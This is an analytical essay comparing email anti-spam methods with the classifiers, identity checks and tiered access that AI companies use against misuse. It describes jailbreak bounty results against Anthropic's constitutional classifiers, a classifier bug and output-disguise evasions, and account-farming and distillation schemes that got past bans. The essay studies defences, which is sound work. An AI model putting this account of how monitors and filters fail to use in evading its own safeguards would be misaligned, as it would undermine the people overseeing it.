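Ramachandran and Feamster's own data undermine the simplest version of the argument. They found short-lived bots and hijacked address blocks, and wrote that using an IP address to pin down a spammer was "now meaningless". A botnet operator had so many addresses that losing one hardly mattered.

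The networks behind the addresses changed much less than the addresses did. Twenty networks sent about 36% of the spam, and the pattern stayed roughly the same throughout the study. But eleven of the twenty were based mainly in the United States, and many of those served large numbers of legitimate customers, so Ramachandran and Feamster thought filtering by network was unlikely to be effective. Although networks were the hardest thing for spammers to change, receivers could not easily block them outright and could only treat a message's network as one reason for suspicion among others.

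In *The Sybil Attack* (Microsoft Research, 2002), Douceur explains why identities are not naturally scarce. In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. Douceur asked whether computers that know nothing about each other could prevent this without a central authority to vouch for them.

One approach is to make each newcomer prove it has its own computing resources by solving a puzzle that takes a certain amount of calculation. A single machine posing as a thousand should not be able to solve a thousand puzzles in time. Douceur found two problems with this approach.

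- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate machine. An attacker with a thousand times that machine's resources can present a thousand identities.
- The puzzles have to go out to everybody at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves one, is accepted, and uses the same machine to solve the next, without limit.

Both problems apply to email. A botnet of 100,000 computers could solve 100,000 puzzles at once, using processors and electricity that its victims paid for. Webmail providers also accept new users all day, so they can't test everyone at once.

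Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If the system accepts anyone whom five members support, an attacker who controls five members can add as many false ones as he likes. Hearn suggested a form of vouching for encrypted mail, in which a sender with a good reputation countersigns a newcomer's messages. As a safeguard, reputations would spread between the two, so a sender who vouched for a spammer would damage his own reputation.

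Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to issue identities, even if their designers don't recognise it as one. Systems that identify computers by IP address or domain name rely on ICANN, the organisation that oversees how both are allocated. He warned that an apparently unrelated change to the addresses, such as a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, could remove these systems' protection.

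Domains and Gmail accounts were scarce only where registrars and Google limited them. Official allocation did not protect blocks of IP addresses from hijacking, because the internet's routers accepted the hijackers' false routing announcements.

Mail providers could still manage with less than Douceur's standard of exactly one identity per participant. They need only make each extra identity cost a spammer more than it earns, because a spammer gains nothing from 10,000 accounts if every one loses money.

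A strict issuer would still have trouble with stolen identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an authority that certifies identities must also find and revoke lost or stolen ones, and in practice it has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two. Someone who hijacks the account of Alice's friend pays almost nothing for it, and the friend's good reputation raises the share of messages that arrive, so in the cost model p falls and r rises. The provider can't simply close the account permanently, because its owner has done nothing wrong.

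### What newcomers pay

If people can easily replace their identities, receivers have reason to distrust every new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss from that distrust in a repeated game with many players. Each round pairs the players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn 0 each. If only one player cheats, he earns 2 and his partner loses 1.

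Everybody can see what a player has done under his current name. If names are permanent, cooperation is stable, because the others can punish a player who cheated in the last round. If a new name is free, the player can cheat, drop the name and return as a newcomer with no record of cheating.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players take advantage of them. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 instead of 1. If he then changes his name and meets an established player, he earns −1 instead of 1, so he loses more than he gained. Keeping his name is better as long as he expects to stay in the game and to meet established players. But honest newcomers are treated the same way, and each such meeting earns the pair a total of 1 instead of 2.

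A gentler rule would distrust newcomers only after an established player had cheated in the previous round. Friedman and Resnick found that a few malicious players or occasional honest mistakes were enough to make this rule fail. They proved that when such mistakes happen in a large population whose members come and go, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer.

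Mail providers impose a version of these dues when they limit a new sender's mail or put some of it in the spam folder. The match with the game is imperfect because large providers can enforce rules centrally. Friedman and Resnick recommend doing so wherever possible and apply their analysis only to what remains. The dues also deter a spammer only if they exceed the spammer's later earnings. A reader commenting on a Krebs on Security article in 2013 complained of networks that built a good reputation with small volumes of mail, then sent heavily and moved on.

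Friedman and Resnick considered charging for entry instead. A slow registration process discourages people from changing names, but it wastes everybody's time. A fee isn't wasted, since somebody receives it, but it keeps out people for whom joining is worth less than the fee. Google's telephone check largely avoided both problems, because honest users already had a number.

Friedman and Resnick preferred an identifier that each person could obtain only once per community, from an issuer who would enforce that limit without linking the identifier to the person's real name. Someone in an online support group for people with AIDS, for example, could then have a lasting reputation there and remain anonymous. Friedman and Resnick showed how to build such identifiers with standard encryption. The hard part for email would be finding an issuer able to check billions of people.

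### The part of the message that stays the same

Spammers can change the wording of a message more easily than their sender identities, but the message must still include whatever the recipient needs in order to respond. An advertisement needs a working link or telephone number, a stock spammer has to name the shares, and a false invoice has to give an account to pay into.

The link also has to keep working for some time. In the Storm study, most visitors to the pharmacy site came within a day of the bot receiving its orders, but about 10% came between a week and a month later. A spammer whose shop disappears after a day loses those later visitors, so he can't change the shop's address as often as the message text.

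A content classifier that looks for these fixed parts is therefore harder to evade than one that looks for phrases, because the spammer has to replace something he needs to get paid. The classifier has less to detect when the fraud starts as a conversation. A message that only asks whether an employee is at her desk contains no link, shares or bank account. But the fraudster needs to receive her answer, so he has to include a reply address that he controls, which is a sender identity.

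## Account controls and content classifiers used against AI misuse

Companies that run AI models use both content classifiers and account controls, as mail providers do. The classifiers check what a user asks and what the model answers. The account controls determine who can use a model, and who can use the abilities that would help an attacker most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed tests of its classifiers, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said more about who may use its cybersecurity tools.

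### How classifiers watch a model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get the models to answer anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. They reason that an amateur who wants to make a chemical weapon needs many detailed answers, which have to be right because he can't check them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to him.

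They defend the model with classifiers that are themselves language models, trained in four steps:

1. Engineers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and restricted content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise one request in many forms. Google trained RETVec on altered spellings for the same reason.
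4. Engineers add a large pool of harmless text and train the classifiers to tell the two kinds apart.

The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Engineers cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

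### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested two versions of this system, and the paper's abstract combines results from both.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. A program compared each answer with those of a model that had no safeguards, and counted the answer if it scored at least half as well. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five.

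One report that had seemed completely successful turned out to exploit a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

This early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for Anthropic to offer it to customers. The second version used smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused 19 more than the model without classifiers (0.38 percentage points), and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But human attackers never tested this version, because their thousands of hours of testing were on the early version with the high refusal rate. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers applied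 it to the subjects covered in the human test.

The paper also shows that the classifiers reduced successful attacks much more than the model's own training did. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

To connect these results to real weapons, Sharma and colleagues used a model they call illustrative. It assumes that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps in a process, as their best tester did, and partial information on the rest. If the steps are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process. A real attacker could look up the missing steps elsewhere, which would make the protection weaker than the model suggests.

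### The 2026 successor

Separate input and output classifiers tended to miss harmful exchanges in which the question and the answer each look harmless alone. To catch these, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the question. It was more reliable but used 50% more compute.

They then reduced compute by using a small classifier to select which exchanges a larger one should read. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one, at about a third of the size, uses about 0.33. The small one read every exchange and passed on about 10%, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange.

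Most of that is the cheap classifier, so they replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. The average cost falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines both judgements:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

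If the threshold were 0 (an invented value), a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give a combined score of −0.25, and the model would continue its answer. A low score from the classifier, which uses more compute, can thus cancel a false alarm from the probe.

Paid testers again tried to break each system, this time with eight questions. The table counts an attack as a serious breach if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as good as an unguarded model's.

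| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is large and easy to explain. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few breaches. If the last system had been no better than the first, the expected number of breaches in 198,000 attempts would have been about 3.7, and testers would still have found one or none about one time in nine.

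Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The rebuilt 2025 design in their own table is a fairer comparison. It refused 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller. The new safeguards' compute figure of 3.5% is relative to the old safeguards. If those still added about 24% to the compute needed to run Claude, the new ones add a little under 1%.

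None of the paid testers in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the British and American government institutes that test AI models and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of the system. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme therefore shows only that breaking the system takes skill and time.

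Evading these classifiers can also make the model less capable. Two methods that disguised the exchange lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

Other companies use similar cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in pictures, which discarded most of the image using a first check that needed little computation.

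### Identity checks and tiers of access

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to require government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that the developer belonged to the organisation. It also expected OpenAI to tie each developer to one organisation, which would make bulk registration harder. But one analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not their individual users.

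For cybersecurity, OpenAI went further and gave different customers different capabilities. Its Daybreak programme sorts approved defenders into two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), as of August 2026 Daybreak Blue offered the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers around it, while Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for advanced work such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable.

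In one test, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced requests, the Blue version 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the classifiers made little difference because the model itself still refused. The model OpenAI let customers use mainly determined what they could do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and judged it the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates an attack. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities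 at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement on known attacks, but the test doesn't measure how Astra would handle new ones. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

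Individuals who want trusted access must show government identification and pass the kind of identity check that banks run on new customers. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose the extra access. The passkey prevents a thief who has stolen only the password from using an approved account. OpenAI reviews each application and may ask what defensive work the applicant wants to do. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

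On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI released it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with further identity requirements and closer monitoring of high-risk requests, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can download other models and strip out the safeguards. NATO's communications agency and the EU's cybersecurity agency are among the organisations with access to OpenAI's cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

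OpenAI has a financial interest in which defenders it admits, because it sells to them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees these sales as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic and Google also put their most capable cyber configurations behind separate tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

### From a flag to a ban

When a classifier flags a request, the flag is also evidence about the account that sent it. OpenAI describes three layers of defence: the model's own refusals, classifiers that run during a conversation, and "offline detection and threat disruption", a search for abuse afterwards. It makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and its monitoring covers more of those accounts' past activity. An account's history therefore affects how strictly the company judges the account's next message, much as a domain's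 score did at Gmail.

One refusal is poor grounds for banning a user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a million exchanges are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic refuses 500 exchanges, at least 490 of which are harmless. Even if the system caught all ten attempts, a company that banned people after one refusal would ban about 49 honest users for every attacker.

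Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. At the same rate, an honest user with 1,000 exchanges a year would expect one refusal every two years, so twenty in a week would stand out. But Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions, so an honest chemist could collect flags quickly. A company then has to find out who the chemist is, which is one purpose of the trusted tiers.

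Other misuse shows up only across many accounts. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and a rival can use it to copy the stronger model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is not suspicious by itself, but it is a sign of copying when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

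Anthropic built classifiers for such patterns and tools that link accounts. It traced the copying through IP addresses and details of the requests, and shared payment methods and synchronised timing also exposed some accounts. Much of this evidence concerned the identity of the senders more than the wording of their requests, and it works the same way as the links Gmail drew between features of different messages.

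### Banned users who come back

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 700 each. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

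The copiers also adapted quickly, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the fraudsters had used most often. An attacker who can pass as a legitimate user gains more from a trusted tier, because it gives such users extra access.

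The stricter checks did not end the problem. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports, citing a later Anthropic disclosure, that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot made more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, almost seven times the 3.4 million Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The increase in copying could be smaller than these counts suggest, because they may cover periods of different lengths and Anthropic may have become better at finding the accounts.

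Moonshot's methods also made the traffic harder to recognise. According to Anthropic, it forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own, sending nearly 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. A classifier would have received ordinary questions from real people. Another company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, which requires no Claude account.

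ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, which identify a paying customer's software. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian article based on a CNBC report, says that criminals also sell compromised accounts for AI services. Banning a stolen account locks out its real owner, and the person misusing it can buy another.

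In the same article, Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that stopping the problem completely is very hard but that slowing it is worth the effort. Two warning signs, according to the article, are accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and many new accounts appearing at once. Both depend on volume, so they would help much less against someone who needs only a few answers.

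Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba did not answer CNBC's questions. OpenAI has given Anthropic's claims some support. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Even if Anthropic had named the wrong companies, the accounts would still show that somebody had got past the sign-up checks thousands of times.

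### Outcomes nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how much real misuse gets past these controls. The published success rates come from tests in which a company recruited the attackers and chose the questions. In ordinary use, a company can count the requests it refused and the accounts it closed, but someone who got a forbidden answer has no reason to report it.

The share of banned users who return is also unknown. A company can count a returning user only if it links the new account to the old one, so it misses those who hide best. Researchers estimated how well Google's sign-up checks worked by buying thousands of accounts and tracking their price, but nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI accounts. Such a study would show whether a ban costs an attacker a few cents or several hundred dollars.

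Nobody has published figures on how often approved users misuse trusted access, or on how much misuse bans prevent beyond what classifiers already stop. Nor has anybody counted the honest people the controls keep out. A refusal rate of 0.05% includes only requests that a classifier stopped, not researchers who gave up asking or developers who could not verify their identity because their country was not on the permitted list.

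## Where the comparison between spam and AI misuse holds and where it fails

Nobody has measured what account controls prevent at AI companies, so people who argue for them have to rely partly on precedent, and email is the closest one. In its strongest form, their argument is that spammers could change their wording far more easily than their sender identities, and people seeking forbidden help from a model can likewise rephrase their requests as often as they like. By this reasoning, AI companies should focus more on who is asking than on what they ask, and should make new accounts hard to get.

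Some AI researchers agree that rewording takes little effort. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares the training that teaches models to refuse with the arms races of cybersecurity, where each patch blocks one method of attack and leaves similar ones open. It recommends replacing patches with principled mechanisms, but those could just as well be inside the model as outside it.

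Classifiers also have an advantage over spam filters because they can check the model's answer, which the user doesn't write, whereas a spammer writes everything the filter reads. Someone misusing a model needs the answer to contain correct and detailed instructions, so he can't vary that part freely, much as a pill advertiser needs a working link. He can ask the model to disguise its answer, but in Anthropic's tests the disguises also made the model much worse at difficult science questions.

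### Proposals to check the customer

OpenAI comes closest to drawing this inference in public. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on who the user is and what evidence shows they can be trusted. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. But OpenAI kept the safeguards on its general models, and Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations because it judged the model too dangerous to release widely.

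*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out a fuller scheme for giving cyber defenders better tools than attackers. The developer would check an organisation's legal status and security practices and the backgrounds of particular employees. Access could end once the customer had finished a stated job, such as fixing previously unknown flaws in one program. An independent body could accredit the experts, so that developers would not have to choose them.

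Other proposals concern the companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to verify customers who use large amounts of computing power and turn away those the government considers dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the scheme would miss some models that malicious people use, because a threshold low enough to cover everything would collect too much information to be useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also give regulators access to the providers' logs. These rules could catch somebody who trains a frontier model, but not somebody who asks an existing model for help.

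Most developers argue for layered safeguards. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* assumes that refusals may never become reliable and examines how a company could manage dangerous customers anyway. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists six kinds of evidence a company could use: the prompt, the model's draft answer, the rest of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. It argues that several detection methods together are much more reliable than any one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) adds penalties. The company first suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, and if the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account.

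An invented calculation shows how classifiers and account controls strengthen each other. Suppose a company closes an account after 20 refused requests, and an attacker keeps buying accounts until one attempt succeeds. A success then costs him

(attempts per success / 20) × price of an account

| Classifier | Accounts cost $0.50 | Accounts cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| One success in 1,000 attempts | $25 | $5,000 |
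| One success in 200,000 attempts | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second row is roughly the rate at which paid testers seriously breached Anthropic's latest system. Improving either control alone would raise the attacker's cost from $25 to $5,000, and improving both would raise it to $1 million.

The calculation fails once somebody finds a jailbreak that succeeds every time, as outside experts did with one version of Anthropic's system. Layers can also share a weakness. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) argues that filters and checks on intent both fail because an attacker can present the same evidence as a legitimate user. Trusted access also removes layers. OpenAI gives approved defenders models with fewer safeguards, so preventing misuse by those accounts depends more on the identity check.

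### Defences where the attack arrives

In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the attacker never shows to the model, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They think the best defences are the mail scanners and lists of bad links that receivers have been improving for two decades.

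Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), extends the argument to a whole attack. The attacker uses AI to read social media profiles, pick out employees, write to them and use the passwords they give away. Each step has innocent uses, and only the attacker's software contains the plan that joins them. A model with much more information about its users might be able to infer their intentions, but the essay rejects this approach because collecting that much personal data would create new risks.

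*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of the points but objects to the blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that this has to be decided case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions. For example, they want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

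They also view account controls more favorably than refusals. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and can sometimes compare them with an attack that has since occurred. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model, and think the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some attackers. But in 2024 they knew of no reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked.

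Their argument exposes a flaw in the comparison with spam filtering. Alice's provider stands between her and every spammer. An AI company instead deals with the attacker while he prepares, as Gmail does at sign-up and as the Brazilian operators did when they blocked port 25. Those controls worked on the spammers who had to pass them, but others opened accounts at Yahoo or sent from other countries.

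### How many successes an attacker needs

Spam pays only in bulk, so a filter that lets one message in a thousand through can make it unprofitable. Somebody who needs a single answer has much less to fear from the same filter. If each of his n attempts independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999^n

which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. Closing accounts helps because it limits n. If the company closes an account after 20 failures, each account gives him a chance of about 2%.

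Raising the price of an account stops a spammer once the account costs more than it earns. A terrorist group or a state's hackers don't need to make a profit, so the price limits them only through their budgets. At $100 an account, a fraudster who needs thousands may go out of business, while a government that needs five can easily pay. Identity checks might still deter an individual who fears arrest, since a passport on file would lead the police to him. They would do less against people abroad, as American courts found with Russian spammers.

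### Who notices the misuse

Email filters learned from the people who received the spam. When a model helps somebody write malware, only the person who asked sees the answer. The victims may encounter the malware weeks later, and they can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

AI companies have to find misuse themselves, with classifiers and with investigators who search old conversations. An account with a clean record may belong to an honest user or to someone whose misuse nobody caught. Complaints come mainly from people who think the company wrongly refused or banned them, so a company hears more about its false positives than about the misuse it misses. In Zheleva and colleagues' email data, the provider heard more about missed spam than about legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam.

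Some misuse becomes public. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a disinformation campaign on social media, which investigators can match to the account that generated its text.

That depends on the company keeping the conversations. OpenAI has agreed to retain no data from some customers, and others reach its models through another company's platform. OpenAI warns both groups that it may limit their access to its more permissive cyber models, because it has less information about who is using them and why. Hearn raised the same problem about reputation systems for encrypted mail.

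### Accounts that attackers buy, steal and combine

The comparison fits best where accounts are easy to get. Spamhaus describes criminals who open accounts on shared mail platforms, often through free trials with little identity checking, build a modest good reputation and then abuse it. Others take over an established account and inherit its reputation. The resellers of access to Claude also relied on accounts opened in bulk.

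Checking identity documents should raise the price of an account far more than a CAPTCHA or a telephone number did. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article from June 2026, reports that one document can verify only one organisation with OpenAI every 90 days. If each account needed its own verified organisation, a reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 documents, and another 20,000 to replace the accounts if OpenAI closed them all within the 90 days.

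Checking identity documents leaves other problems unsolved. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of biology questions that models should refuse, warns that approved users can share their credentials, that impostors can fool the check, and that knowing who somebody is does not reveal what he intends. In *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, the libertarian Cato Institute imagines a security tester for a group of rural hospitals and a member of a ransomware gang entering the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. If the company asks what they are doing, the tester will tell the truth and the gang member will lie. Cato therefore expects such checks to "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

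Someone who steals a verified account avoids the document check. Google shut out most email hijackers by evaluating each sign-in and asking for further proof of identity when one looked suspicious. That works less well for stolen API keys, because software uses them without a person present to respond.

Splitting a task over several accounts resembles snowshoe sending, except that the pieces don't have to look alike. An attacker can use one account to summarise an employee's public profile, another to write a friendly email, and a different company's model to debug a script. Cato compares this with bank customers who break up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold at which American banks must file a report. It argues that the trick is cheaper with AI and much harder to spot.

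A company that wants to catch this needs evidence from other users' conversations, the fifth kind on Google DeepMind's list. If the attacker uses several companies, those companies would have to pool what they know, as mail receivers did through blacklists. But a conversation log reveals far more about a customer than a listed IP address does.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An attacker can run such a model on his own computer, where no company can watch him or close his account. Email has no real counterpart to this, because a spammer with his own server still had to connect to Alice's. The blog Educated Guesswork concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical and that defenders have to concentrate on the consequences.

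Kapoor and Narayanan develop this in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and think hostile states can catch up in the same time. They argue that restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They favour paying people who find software flaws, and testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long been free to everyone and became a core tool for defenders.

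Companies that restrict access reply that a head start of a few months is worth having because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and that AI could favour attackers for a time, as early internet worms did. They also admit that poorly defended institutions are at real risk. But a head start does not protect institutions, such as hospitals, that never install the repairs.

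### What identity checks cost honest users

Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. These users must show a physical government-issued ID and sometimes take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic says it does not train models on them but can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy in force from July also mentions a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesman said this applied to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal.

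Some users were angry enough about Claude's identity checks to say they were cancelling, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) noted that ChatGPT and Gemini did not require such checks. If only one company checks identities, it therefore risks losing honest customers along with dishonest ones. ChatGPT may since have added similar checks, as Wallstreetcn describes a screenshot from June in which it asks a user for a document and a live video.

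Cato's main privacy worry is that if AI companies had to log their customers' security work, a single breach could show attackers which firms were examining which systems and where the weak points were. Researchers and journalists who ask how an attack works might stop asking, or move to foreign models. Identity checks also exclude people without the right documents. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses digital identity cards and temporary paper ones. Google's telephone check probably excluded fewer people.

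Supporters of checking users reply that the alternative is often to refuse everyone. *BioTIER* points out that needless refusals burden scientists who have legitimate questions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified users and purposes because suppressing whole fields of knowledge could hold back medicine and defensive research.

Checks may also favour large companies. Cato expects enforcement to burden start-ups most, because they spend proportionately more on compliance, and therefore to protect the AI companies that already dominate. Operators of small mail servers faced a similar problem as the big providers tightened their rules. OpenAI says it wants to reach defenders "large and small" by automating its decisions, and one of its researchers told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

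The two sides also disagree about what the experience of banks shows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls customer checks for AI a natural extension of their success in finance. Cato replies that in one year American bank reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about 100,000 reports for each investigation. That count leaves out other agencies' cases and any criminals the rules deterred, so it probably understates how well the system works. Even Cato accepts customer checks when a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable models.

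### Bulk fraud, cyber intrusion and weapons

The spam precedent is strong for bulk fraud, which needs volume and profit and reaches people who can report it. But it mostly supports controls run by email providers and banks. Czybik and colleagues wrote their phishing emails with models on their own machines, so closing accounts at a large AI company would not have stopped them. Account controls are more useful against people who copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk, because the AI company is the victim and sees every request.

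The spam precedent is weaker for cyber intrusion, but still useful. An intrusion can take many requests, which gives a company a history to judge. A penetration tester and a ransomware gang may send the same prompts, so classifying the text can't separate them. A verified identity adds information, even if some criminals lie successfully. But one successful intrusion can be enough to cause serious harm, and downloadable models soon catch up with the ones companies control. At most, account controls can be expected to give defenders better tools than attackers for a while.

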